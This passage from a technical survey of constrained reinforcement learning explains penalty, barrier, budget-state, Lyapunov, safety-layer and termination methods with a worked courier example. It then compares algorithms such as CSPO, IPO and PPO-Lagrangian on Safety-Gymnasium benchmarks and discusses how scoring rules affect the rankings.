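When the estimates are noisy, maximising the exact-penalty objective no longer gives the solution to the constrained problem. The courier ends up slightly over the limit if the penalty coefficient κ is small, and leaves most of its allowance unused if κ is large.

Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set κ. The program can start with a low κ and multiply it by a constant after every gradient step, up to a maximum, stopping the update when the policy leaves the trust region. Alternatively, it can rescale the reward and cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and keep κ fixed. They found that, with this rescaling, a fixed κ gave good results across tasks and a wide range of values worked.

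For the courier, rescaling raises the smallest workable κ from 0.6 to 1 and makes it independent of the reward's scale. In a larger task, the standard deviations change from batch to batch, which changes this minimum. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses the rescaled version to train a walking robot, with a separately tuned κ for each constraint. Each limit therefore still needs its own weight, although that weight only has to be large enough.

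### Logarithmic barriers and IPO

A barrier function starts to act before the policy reaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, borrow the idea from interior-point methods, which approach the solution of an optimisation problem from inside the feasible set. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds a logarithm of the remaining margin to PPO's objective:

maximise J_r(π) + (1/t) · log(b − J_c(π))

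The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. A larger t weakens the barrier at every margin, so the best policy lies closer to the limit.

At t = 10 the courier maximises 4 + 6p + log(3 − 10p)/10. The maximum is at p ≈ 0.283, where the cost is about 2.83 and the reward is 5.7, a loss of 0.1 compared with the best feasible policy. The barrier acts like a weight on cost of

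1/(t(b − J_c(π)))

which is about 0.03 at p = 0 and reaches 0.6, the optimal multiplier, at the solution.

Liu and colleagues prove that with m constraints the loss in reward is at most m/t, and the courier loses exactly that much. The proof treats the implied weights as Lagrange multipliers. At the solution, each weight times its margin equals 1/t, so the dual function exceeds the policy's reward by m/t. The dual function is never below the best feasible reward, so the policy's reward is at most m/t below that best. Like P3O's proof, this one assumes that the policy found maximises the Lagrangian, but training a neural network may only find a point where the gradient is zero.

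In tests, raising t increased both reward and cost and slowed convergence. Since reward and cost both rose with t, a designer can find a suitable value by binary search. The primal-dual baseline needed a grid search over its initial multiplier and learning rate.

C-TRPO slows a policy down near the limit without changing which policy is best, whereas IPO's barrier keeps penalising cost that the limit allows. When Liu and colleagues raised the Point-Gather limit to one bomb per episode, CPO's agent collected about one and IPO's about 0.25, for almost the same reward. The courier, however, loses 0.6 of reward for every unit of cost it leaves unused.

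### Crossing the barrier

A logarithmic barrier takes the logarithm of the margin, which is undefined when the margin is negative, so a courier that starts at p = 0.5, with a margin of −2, has no objective to improve. Estimation error can also make a feasible policy appear to exceed the limit. At the courier's solution the margin is 0.17, so with a standard error of 0.5, about 37% of the cost estimates would be above the limit of 3.

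An estimate of 2.99 gives an implied weight of 10, about 17 times the correct one. At an estimate of 3.1, the same formula gives a weight of −1, and the update rewards the courier for going faster. The program therefore needs a separate rule for estimates at or above the limit, such as minimising cost until the policy is feasible again or switching to a large positive weight.

The algorithm in the IPO paper includes no such rule. Yet in Point-Gather the untrained agent collected about 0.8 bombs, and the limit in the main comparison was 0.1, so training almost certainly began outside the feasible set. IPO still ended with more reward and less cost than CPO there, which suggests that the code handled infeasible policies in a way the theory doesn't cover.

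Later results for IPO are less favourable. Belouadah and colleagues trained it on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its final average cost exceeded the limit on eight of them, by as much as 9.7. An exact barrier would have kept all of these costs below 25.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a barrier with an exact linear penalty, which applies when an update leaves C-TRPO's trust region. This region shrinks as the policy approaches the cost limit. If the policy already exceeds the limit, the method uses P3O's objective, so it can recover. The penalty weight follows a linear schedule during training.

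### EPO: stronger penalties for larger violations

P3O's penalty pushes equally hard against small and large violations. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, argue that this is too weak when a policy is far over the limit. Their method, EPO, mixes a linear and a quadratic penalty. With x as the rescaled violation, it maximises

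reward − (1/μ) · (αx + (1 − α)x²)

where α is 1 for violations up to ½, 0.5 from there to 1, and 0 above 1. The linear term has a slope of 1 and the quadratic term a slope of 2x, so the quadratic term is steeper whenever x is above ½. Two neural networks learn to predict the linear and quadratic penalties, but α follows this fixed rule.

Gao and colleagues prove that as μ shrinks, the violation never grows and the solutions approach the constrained optimum. With the linear penalty alone, a finite weight is enough to reach that optimum, provided 1/μ exceeds the largest multiplier. Both results assume that training finds the global maximum for every μ, and the result that the violation never grows also requires α to stay fixed.

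In practice, EPO replaces max(0, x) with the smooth function log(1 + eˣ) to avoid the sudden change of slope at the limit. This function is also positive below the limit, so feasible policies are penalised too. Applied directly to the courier's excess cost with α = 1, it gives a cost of 3.4 at a weight of 1 and only 0.25 at a weight of 10. Since EPO increases the weight during training, it may become too cautious. Measurements by Belouadah and colleagues are consistent with this. EPO's average cost was within the limit of 25 in eight of nine tasks, but below 14 in four of the five locomotion tasks.

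### A quadratic penalty for constrained exploration

Montenegro and colleagues regularise the multiplier and obtain a purely quadratic penalty, β · max(0, J_c(π) − b)², which leaves a small violation that shrinks as β grows. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses the same kind of penalty for exploration and also guarantees that the last policy is nearly feasible.

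Their agent receives no reward. It aims to maximise the entropy of its occupancy measure, which means spreading its visits over states and actions as evenly as possible, while staying within a cost limit. A courier with this aim would choose p = 0.5 without a limit and p = 0.3 with one. If costs are multiplied by 1 − γ, the penalised solution is p ≈ 0.334 at β = 10 and 0.304 at β = 100.

Entropy is not a sum of per-step rewards, so standard value functions don't apply. Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP) instead estimates the occupancy measure from each batch and gives every state-action pair a temporary reward equal to how much one more visit would change the objective. Rarely visited pairs get a high reward. If the policy exceeds the limit, costly pairs get a deduction proportional to the violation. An ordinary policy-gradient step then uses these rewards.

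For finite problems, Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy's expected entropy is within ε of the best and its expected violation is at most ε. This requires a β of order 1/ε and about 1/ε⁶ sampled runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The expected violation averages only the amounts above the limit, so training runs that end below it cannot offset runs that end above it. The theorem requires a finite optimal multiplier with no duality gap, but not strict feasibility. It also requires that small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to small changes in the policy's parameters. They verify this last condition for a table of action probabilities, but not for neural networks.

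In a grid-world experiment with ten seeds, 92% of PGP's policies over the last 1,000 epochs exceeded the limit by at most 0.01, compared with 51% for a tuned primal-dual method, whose cost kept oscillating around the limit. Once β was large enough for feasibility, raising it further mainly slowed training. Convergence took about 5,000 epochs at β = 1 and 10,000 at β = 100.

In a second task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far. In the last 500 epochs, 94% of PGP's policies were within the same tolerance of 0.01, compared with 53% for the primal-dual method. The final entropy showed no clear trend as β rose from 10 to 200, but at β = 200 the average final cost was 13.7 below the limit, where the penalty is zero. The task therefore shows that PGP can stay feasible with a neural network, but it is a weak test of how closely a quadratic penalty can hold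 a policy to a binding limit.

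## Limits on every episode or every step

The methods described so far aim to keep the expected cost within its limit. A policy with a cost of zero in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5% has an expected cost of 25, so it meets a limit of 25 even though some episodes reach twenty times that limit.

Training can produce such policies even in a deterministic environment. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) built a double-pendulum task in which better performance also raised the cost. CPO and a version of TRPO with a learned multiplier both met the limit on average by pursuing the task when started in some positions and staying safe when started in others. Some runs resembled those of an agent trained without constraints.

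### Kinds of limit and their strength

Let C be the total cost of one episode. The table applies each kind of limit to the policy above, with b = 25.

| Limit | Requirement | Does the policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ b | Yes, exactly |
| Chance | P(C > b) ≤ δ | Only if δ is at least 0.05 |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | Average of C over the worst fraction q of episodes ≤ b | No, for any q below 1 |
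| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ b) = 1 | No |
| Anytime | P(cost so far ≤ b at every step) = 1 | No |
| Per-step | c_t ≤ w at every step | Depends on how the 500 is spread over the steps |

CVaR has a formula that an algorithm can optimise without sorting the episodes:

CVaR = min over ν of ( ν + E[C − ν]₊ / q )

The best ν is the cost that separates the worst fraction q of episodes from the rest. For the worst tenth, ν is 0 and the CVaR is 0.05 × 500/0.1 = 250.

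An almost-sure limit implies the CVaR, chance and expected-cost limits for the same b. A CVaR limit implies the expected-cost limit, because the mean cost of the worst episodes is at least the mean cost of all episodes. It also implies the chance limit with δ = q, because if more than a fraction q of episodes exceeded b, the worst fraction q would have a mean cost above b.

Neither a chance limit nor an expected-cost limit is always stricter than the other. A chance limit ignores the size of a violation, so a policy that costs 5,000 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest can meet one with δ = 0.05, even though its expected cost is 250. Conversely, a policy that is equally likely to cost 20 or 30 meets an expected-cost limit of 25 but exceeds 25 in half of its episodes.

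If costs are never negative, the running total cannot fall, so almost-sure and anytime limits are equivalent. The two can differ if some costs are negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose budget is its tank. Refuelling then has a negative cost. A car with a 50-litre tank might need 60 litres to reach a station that supplies 40. Its total cost would be 20 litres, which is within the budget, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

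Per-step limits suit damage or accidents, which a single action can cause. Over 1,000 steps, a per-step limit w of 0.5 allows a total cost of up to 500, while a limit of 0.025 allows at most 25. If safe steps have a cost of 0 and unsafe steps a cost of 1, any w below 1 forbids every unsafe step.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A policy that depends only on the current state cannot adapt to the costs it has already incurred. Suppose a courier is offered two deliveries. The first uses either the whole budget or none of it, at random, and the second offers a large reward but uses the whole budget. Under an anytime limit, a courier that ignores past costs must always decline the second delivery, while one that tracks them can accept it whenever the first used none of the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even with one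 state, two actions and two steps.

Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state:

z_0 = b, z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

The division by γ accounts for discounting, since later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them. The agent gets its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty of −n at every step once z is negative.

The courier starts with z = 3. Three fast deliveries reduce z to 2.22, 1.36 and 0.40. A fourth would make z negative, so the courier delivers slowly until step 12, when z has grown to 1.03, enough for another fast delivery. This is the same timetable as in the first section, and it stays within the limit on every run.

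The method needs only a measurement of the cost at each step, not a model of the environment. Because it changes only the environment, it works with PPO, TRPO and many other algorithms. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite objective solves the almost-sure problem. With a finite penalty n, the best achievable objective only approaches that of the almost-sure problem as n grows, and an agent may still accept a small risk of exceeding the cost limit.

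In a pendulum task with a budget of 30, three algorithms with the added state stayed within budget on every test run, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods did not. The test covered five training seeds with 100 runs each, and 500 runs without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. The result therefore doesn't establish that policies trained with the added state are safe with probability one, as Sootla and colleagues describe them. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget.

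The double-pendulum agent behaved like an unconstrained one without the penalty, and it left much of its budget unused and performed worse without the added state. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably because large penalties made training numerically unstable.

Because the budget is now an input, one policy can work with many limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, and it stayed within budgets of 40, 60 and 80 in testing. They did not consider several constraints at once, each of which would add a dimension to the state. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

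### What is hard to compute

If costs are 0 or 1 and the budget is 25, the remaining budget has only 26 possible values and is easy to add to a small known model. But in general, finding the best policy under an anytime limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

McMahan and Zhu prove this with the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At step i the agent can take item i, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, or leave it. The proof needs only one state and two actions. Each set of items can have a different total weight, so the number of totals to track can double with every step. With two constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, so accepting a lower reward doesn't make the problem easier.

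Allowing a small violation of the limit makes the problem tractable. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so the rounded total for an episode is at most ε below the true one. Every policy that respects the limit under the true costs also respects it under the rounded costs. The best policy under rounded costs therefore earns at least as much as the best feasible one, and it exceeds the limit by at most ε. Rounding also leaves at most about H²c_max/ε different totals, where c_max is the largest cost of a step, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time, provided that the number of constraints is fixed and c_max is not exponentially large.

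In tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximate method took two seconds for 100 steps when it was allowed to exceed the budget by 10%.

Planning against b − ε removes the violation but can greatly reduce the reward. An item that weighs exactly b no longer fits, and it may have been the only valuable one. In the expected-cost problem, the best reward is a concave function of the limit, so it cannot drop abruptly like this if some policy's expected cost is still below the tighter limit. In McMahan and Zhu's random test problems, the strictly feasible policies earned almost as much reward as those that could exceed the limit.

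*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a related approximation for deterministic policies, which also covers expected-cost limits but handles only one constraint at a time. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the idea to several constraints, to chance limits and to mixtures of types. One example is a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an expected limit on CO2 and a chance limit on wear. Among the standard kinds of limit, only expected cost is easy to handle exactly, and only if the policy may randomise.

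An expected cost depends on every branch that a run might take, so tracking past costs isn't enough. McMahan instead has the agent assign a budget b_{s'} to each possible next state, along with choosing an action:

c(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) b_{s'} ≤ b

If every later choice stays within its own budget, the whole policy stays within the original one. Dividing the budget among the next states is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm goes through them one at a time and rounds the partial totals. The resulting policy achieves at least the best feasible reward and exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a chance limit, the guarantee is P(C > b + ε) ≤ δ + ε.

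With m constraints, S states and A actions, the running time is of order

H^(6m+1) · S^(4m+2) · A / ε^(3m)

multiplied by a factor for the range of the costs. Halving ε takes 8 times as long with one constraint and 64 times with two. For an episode of 1,000 steps and one constraint, the first factor alone is 10²¹. The theorem thus settles a question of principle that had been open for over a decade, but it does not provide a practical algorithm for long episodes. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds its limits by at most ε is NP-hard.

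### Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov methods also replace a limit on the total with conditions on individual steps, but the total is again an expected one. What they add is a guarantee for every policy during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a feasible baseline policy and construct a function L(s) that caps the expected future cost from each state. In discounted form, L has to satisfy L(s_0) ≤ b at the starting state, and the baseline has to satisfy

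Σ_a π(a|s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) L(s') ] ≤ L(s) in every state s

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality is also feasible, because applying the inequality step by step replaces L with actual costs and gives J_c(π) ≤ L(s_0) ≤ b. With L fixed, the condition at each state is linear in that state's action probabilities, so the program can improve the policy state by state without leaving the feasible set.

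The choice of L determines how much the policy can change. If the baseline is "always slow", the courier could set L to the baseline's expected cost, which is 0, but this permits only slow deliveries. Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost to each step to use the remaining margin. For the courier, an auxiliary cost of 0.3 gives L = 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The condition is then p + 0.9 × 3 ≤ 3, which permits any p up to the optimal 0.3. In general, they prove that the permitted set contains an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy.

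If the model is known, the program can compute L exactly. Otherwise it must learn the cost values, and if it underestimates them, a policy can pass the test and still exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues add that the method must solve a linear programme at every interaction step. Even with exact values, the policy that costs 500 in one episode out of twenty can pass, because L bounds only the average.

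### Safety layers

A safety layer enforces per-step limits by correcting each action just before the agent carries it out. If the policy proposes action a, the layer solves

minimise ½‖a' − a‖² subject to c(s, a') ≤ w

and the agent performs a' instead. When the cost function is unknown, a second neural network can learn to predict it. If the prediction is linear in the action, with gradient g, the solution is a short formula:

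a' = a − [ĉ(s, a) − w]₊ g / ‖g‖²

where ĉ is the predicted cost. Suppose the courier can choose any speed x between 0 and 1, at a cost of x per step. With a per-step limit of 0.3, the layer would change a proposed speed of 0.8 to 0.3 and leave a speed of 0.2 alone.

If the cost function is known and every state has a safe action, no step breaks the limit, even at the start of training. A learned predictor can't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues point out that the agent inevitably visits some unsafe states when it doesn't know their costs in advance. In their view, model-free learning can avoid all unsafe actions only if a person watches the agent and blocks them, which takes too much human time in complex environments.

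Checking only the next step is another weakness. A car that is already too fast to stop before an obstacle may have no safe action left, so the constraint has to cover speed and distance well before a collision is imminent.

The correction can also distort learning. Policies for continuous actions usually sample actions from a Gaussian distribution, and Liu and colleagues note that projecting these actions can bias the policy gradient. In the courier example, proposed speeds of 0.5 and 0.8 are both corrected to 0.3 and lead to the same delivery, but they count as different actions in the gradient.

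### Terminating the reward after a violation

Constraints as Terminations (CaT) needs neither a correction nor a prediction of cost. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, reduce the agent's current and future rewards whenever it violates a constraint. In training, the agent maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t · (1 − δ_0)(1 − δ_1)…(1 − δ_t) · r_t ]

where δ_t is the probability that the reward ends at step t:

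δ = max over i of p_i · min(1, violation of constraint i / recent largest violation of i)

The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, so it can learn how to recover. The designer sets the maximum termination probability, p_i, for each constraint. This probability is 1 for "hard" constraints, such as a collision of the robot's body, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for "soft" ones. The change to PPO takes a few lines of code.

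The cost limit b does not appear in these formulas. If each fast delivery had δ = 0.1, "always fast" would be worth 4.7 to the courier and "always slow" 4. With δ = 0.15, "always fast" would be worth only 3.6. So the termination probability acts like a fixed penalty weight. The better of these two policies changes from "always fast" to "always slow" at about δ = 0.13, and no value of δ makes the policy with a cost return of 3 the only optimal one. CaT is therefore better suited to limits the robot should almost never exceed, such as the torque on a joint, than to budgets it should use up. It doesn't guarantee any particular violation rate, even for hard constraints.

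Making every constraint hard prevents learning because an untrained robot always violates something. When Chane-Sane and colleagues tried this with more than 60 constraint terms, the robot earned no reward. With soft constraints, a simulated four-legged robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% under their own version of P3O, and earned about 15% more reward than under P3O. On a real Solo-12 robot, the policies got over stairs, a slope and a platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

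CaT also fails if rewards can be negative, because the agent then benefits from ending a stream of penalties. To discourage power use without this problem, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual penalty with a positive reward that grows as power use falls.

The robot has four legs and an arm, and must bring its gripper to a given position and orientation on rough ground under lunar gravity. Six soft constraints cover joint positions, speeds and torques, body speed, tilt and the distribution of force across the feet. Five hard constraints cover falls, collisions, body height and foot impacts. The termination probabilities for soft constraints start at 0.05 and rise to 0.25 or 0.9 over the first 60% of training. Training 4,096 simulated robots in parallel took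 about five hours on one graphics card.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues then tested the policy for one ten-second episode in each of 4,096 simulated environments. The gripper ended on average 4 cm and 8.1 degrees from its target. The robots never violated a hard constraint. The most frequent violation of a soft constraint, exceeding a body speed of 0.25 metres per second, occurred 0.08% of the time.

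These are averages over all episodes, so, like an expected-cost limit, they don't show how violations are distributed across episodes. A rate of 0.08% could mean that most robots were slightly too fast for less than one control step, or that about three of the 4,096 were too fast throughout. The tests were also run only in simulation and included no competing method. Later work has extended the technique beyond PPO. *LoComposition* (2026), a paper on four-legged walking, cites an extension that can reuse data from earlier policies and was tested on a simulated humanoid with muscles.

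## How the methods compare on control benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare these methods on simulated robots, and many recent papers use the same suite of tasks and cost limit of 25 per episode. In a 2026 comparison of twelve methods on nine tasks, CSPO, the Lagrangian method that scales its correction by the cost gradient, stayed within the limit on every task. It usually had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit, but its lead was often smaller than the uncertainty. The ranking of the other methods depends on how much excess cost the scoring rule allows.

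### Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Liu and colleagues describe it as a kit in which the user combines a robot, a task and a set of things to avoid. The Point robot turns and moves forwards or backwards, Car steers with two driven front wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. The task is to reach a series of positions (Goal), press a series of buttons (Button) or move a box (Push). The robot should also keep out of marked circles called hazards and avoid fragile vases, rigid pillars, the wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each kind has its own cost signal at every step, and there is also a combined signal, so a designer can limit the total cost or each kind separately.

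Safety Gym relied on an interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that has had no updates since 2021. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, works with MuJoCo directly. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, the new suite adds two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), tasks for several agents, and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. It also has Velocity tasks, which reward a robot for moving forward but impose a cost for going too fast. The same paper introduced SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and analysed them in 54 environments. Many of the same developers later published OmniSafe, the library used for the twelve-method comparison.

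The limit of 25 is a convention that stays the same whether an unsafe step means brushing against a vase or running slightly too fast.

### Twelve methods on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on four navigation tasks (Goal and Button, each with Point and Car) and five Velocity tasks. They trained each method with five random seeds, which means five separate runs, for ten million steps per run. The scores are interquartile means over the last 100 of 500 epochs. An interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the values. The table gives the return and then the cost, with a 95% interval for the cost, for eight of the methods on three tasks:

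| Method | PointGoal | Humanoid | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 at 23.7 ± 0.4 | 6,497 at 18.0 ± 3.1 | 2,008 at 15.5 ± 4.1 |
| APPO | 23.1 at 24.3 ± 0.5 | 6,093 at 25.3 ± 0.4 | 1,771 at 23.1 ± 0.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 at 22.0 ± 1.6 | 6,415 at 25.49 ± 0.7 | 1,841 at 24.6 ± 3.6 |
| PID control | 6.4 at 25.1 ± 3.7 | 6,417 at 26.4 ± 0.6 | 2,798 at 24.2 ± 0.4 |
| FOCOPS | 15.6 at 30.8 ± 2.7 | 5,296 at 26.7 ± 2.6 | 2,871 at 20.3 ± 3.5 |
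| C-TRPO | 19.3 at 24.8 ± 0.2 | 5,451 at 15.9 ± 0.8 | 2,749 at 15.3 ± 5.2 |
| IPO | 23.4 at 27.5 ± 0.5 | 6,270 at 30.4 ± 4.2 | 1,826 at 23.8 ± 0.8 |
| EPO | 20.2 at 24.6 ± 1.4 | 5,746 at 13.1 ± 0.5 | 2,102 at 10.9 ± 2.9 |

CSPO's strongest result is its compliance. On all nine tasks, its whole cost interval lies below 25. PPO-Lagrangian achieved that on only one, PointGoal.

The evidence that CSPO achieves higher returns is weaker. On PointGoal its return is 23.8 ± 0.75 and APPO's is 23.1 ± 0.35, so the intervals overlap. On the half-cheetah, FOCOPS, PID control, C-TRPO and EPO all had higher returns than CSPO while staying within the limit, and FOCOPS's return was 43% higher. The half-cheetah returns fall into two groups, around 1,800 to 2,100 and around 2,750 to 2,900. Training may tend to settle into one of two gaits. If so, CSPO's average, which has a wide interval of ± 416, could be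 a mixture of both.

Belouadah and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves in OmniSafe, which keeps the network size, training budget and most other settings the same. The choice of settings can still favour one method, though. They list a single configuration of each baseline for all nine tasks, including fixed penalty factors of 20 for P3O and 10 for IPO, whereas CSPO's main setting, α, had one value for navigation and another for locomotion.

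### When a small excess counts as a violation

Belouadah and colleagues treat any average cost above 25 as a failure, so PPO-Lagrangian fails on the humanoid, where its cost was 25.49 ± 0.7. That is 2% over the limit, but the excess is smaller than the uncertainty, so the result is consistent with policies that respect the limit. Even if PPO-Lagrangian passed, CSPO would still come first on this task because it earned about 1% more reward at a much lower cost.

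On CarGoal, the tolerance does change which method ranks first. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher reward than CSPO (27.7 against 27.1) but also a higher cost (26.8 ± 2.0 against 24.0 ± 0.4). Its cost exceeds the limit, so CSPO ranks first with no tolerance, but a tolerance of 2 is enough to put PPO-Lagrangian ahead.

The next table shows how many of the nine tasks each method fails under each of four scoring rules. In the last column, a method fails a task only if its excess is larger than the half-width of its interval.

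| Method | No tolerance | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 | Excess larger than uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-TRPO | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PID control | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| IPO | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

With no tolerance, C-TRPO looks safer than PPO-Lagrangian because it exceeds the cost limit on fewer tasks. If costs up to 1 above the limit are allowed, PPO-Lagrangian looks safer, because enough of its violations fall within that tolerance, while all of C-TRPO's are at least 3.3 above the limit.

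Under a rule without tolerance, methods that hold their true cost exactly at the limit fail about half the time because of sampling noise. Training with a small safety margin would avoid most of these failures. A tolerance based on the uncertainty has the opposite problem, because it is most lenient towards methods with erratic results. PID control passes on PointGoal under that rule, with a cost of 25.1 ± 3.7, but its true cost could easily be 28.

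The FCPO paper compares five methods on eight tasks. For each task, Sun and colleagues pick the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25, or the method with the lowest cost if none qualifies. On PointGoal all five methods exceeded 25, so they picked CPO, with a reward of 20.0 and a cost of 26.5, over FCPO, with a reward of 21.3 and a cost of 29.8. With a tolerance of 5, all five would have qualified and FCPO would have won. The cost of individual trials had a standard deviation of about 26 for both methods, so even with 100 trials each, the difference in average cost would be smaller than its standard error.

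### Agreement with other comparisons

Six tasks and four baselines appear in both papers. The returns mostly agree:

| Task and method | Belouadah and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, CPO | 22.6 at 26.9 | 20.0 at 26.5 |
| PointGoal, FOCOPS | 15.6 at 30.8 | 16.7 at 29.3 |
| PointGoal, PID control | 6.4 at 25.1 | 9.4 at 28.6 |
| Humanoid, CPO | 6,213 at 18.3 | 6,388 at 0.2 |
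| Humanoid, PID control | 6,417 at 26.4 | 6,408 at 36.5 |
| Half-cheetah, FOCOPS | 2,871 at 20.3 | 2,875 at 0.5 |

The costs are similar on PointGoal but differ on the Velocity tasks. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues tested each policy without random exploration. A robot running just below the speed limit will sometimes exceed it if its actions are noisy, but rarely if they are not. The cost measured during training is therefore a poor predictor of the same policy's cost in a test without noise, and can be too high or too low. PID control on the humanoid had a higher cost in the test, but that figure comes from a single trained policy, which may have been a bad one.

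Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, ran OmniSafe's algorithms on a much smaller problem. An agent walks through one, two or three rooms to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a marked cell, with a budget of 5. They consider it unclear whether more reward justifies a slightly higher cost, and think the answer depends on the task. They avoid the question in their main score by counting the training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the budget. Like a chance limit, this score does not depend on the size of a violation.

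In the one-room version, PPO and TRPO with PID control did best, reaching the goal safely in over 80% of episodes by the end of training. With two or three rooms, only SafeDSR, the method Girstl and colleagues propose, did so consistently. It makes separate predictions of where the agent will go and the cost of each place. Many of the other agents got stuck, and those trained with PID control tended to stay in corners, away from the marked cells.

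PID control also got little reward in both papers' PointGoal tests, so it seems to be too cautious when hazards lie near the route. The default gains may be the cause. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR but used OmniSafe's default settings for the baselines, and they acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged the baselines. In all three comparisons, the researchers were also testing their own method.

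### Violations that final averages hide

A final average leaves out most of the training run. Liu and colleagues suggest also reporting the total cost divided by the number of steps taken, which includes early violations. Belouadah and colleagues add three measures, all based on the average episode cost in each epoch of 20,000 steps:

- **Violation frequency** is the fraction of epochs with a cost above the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training.
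- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- **Reward preservation** is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

On the humanoid, each of the first three columns below has a different winner:

| Method | Final cost | Epochs over the limit | Time to safety | Reward preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 18.0 | 101 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
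| APPO | 25.3 | 135 | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.49 | 140 | 9.7 | 1.01 |
| PID control | 26.4 | 124 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| FOCOPS | 26.7 | 79 | 8.1 | 1.03 |

CSPO finished with a cost well below the limit but exceeded the limit in 101 epochs. This is 29% of the last 350 epochs, if the count covers the same period as the violation frequency. FOCOPS exceeded the limit in fewer epochs but finished with a higher cost.

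These measures are sensitive to noise, because an epoch's average cost comes from only about 20 full-length episodes. With a standard deviation of 30 per episode, as in the earlier example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy with a true cost of 24 would appear to violate the limit in about 44% of epochs. Violation frequency therefore depends partly on how close to the limit a method operates. Noise also creates many brief violations, which lower the average time to safety. Violation frequency also ignores the size of each violation.

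Reward preservation is close to 1 for most methods and tasks, so it rarely distinguishes the methods, and it can mislead when returns are near zero. On CarButton, PID control has a value of 0.83, but its final return was negative, so this need not mean a 17% loss. A return that improves from −1.6 to −1.3 also gives a ratio of about 0.8.

The interquartile mean hides bad runs even at the end of training. Suppose five runs finish with costs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 60. The ordinary mean is 29.2, but the interquartile mean is 22 because it excludes the fifth run. This is useful for judging what a method typically achieves, since one extreme result can't dominate the score, but less suitable for judging safety, where the fifth run may matter most.

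Averaging over episodes also hides individual failures. In the test by Sun and colleagues, PID control on the humanoid had an average cost of 36.5 with a standard deviation of 50.3. Costs can't be negative, so a spread this large means some trials had costs far above the average.

### From simulated robots to physical ones

*Safety-Gymnasium* notes that most agents train in simulation, where safety is of little concern, but predicts that more will train directly in the real world. The benchmark runs would be hard to repeat there. At 20 steps per second, ten million steps take almost six days of continuous operation. CSPO spent 101 epochs over the limit on the humanoid, which would be 28 hours at that rate, and a physical humanoid might not survive the falls of early training.

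Simulated costs are also easier to measure than physical ones. A simulated hazard is a circle on the ground, so the simulator can compute exactly when a robot enters it, and it records every contact. A physical robot needs sensors to detect such events, and no multiplier or trust region can respond to a collision that the sensors miss. A cost of 1 for touching a vase also leaves out how hard the robot hit it, so two policies with an average cost of 20 could cause very different amounts of damage.

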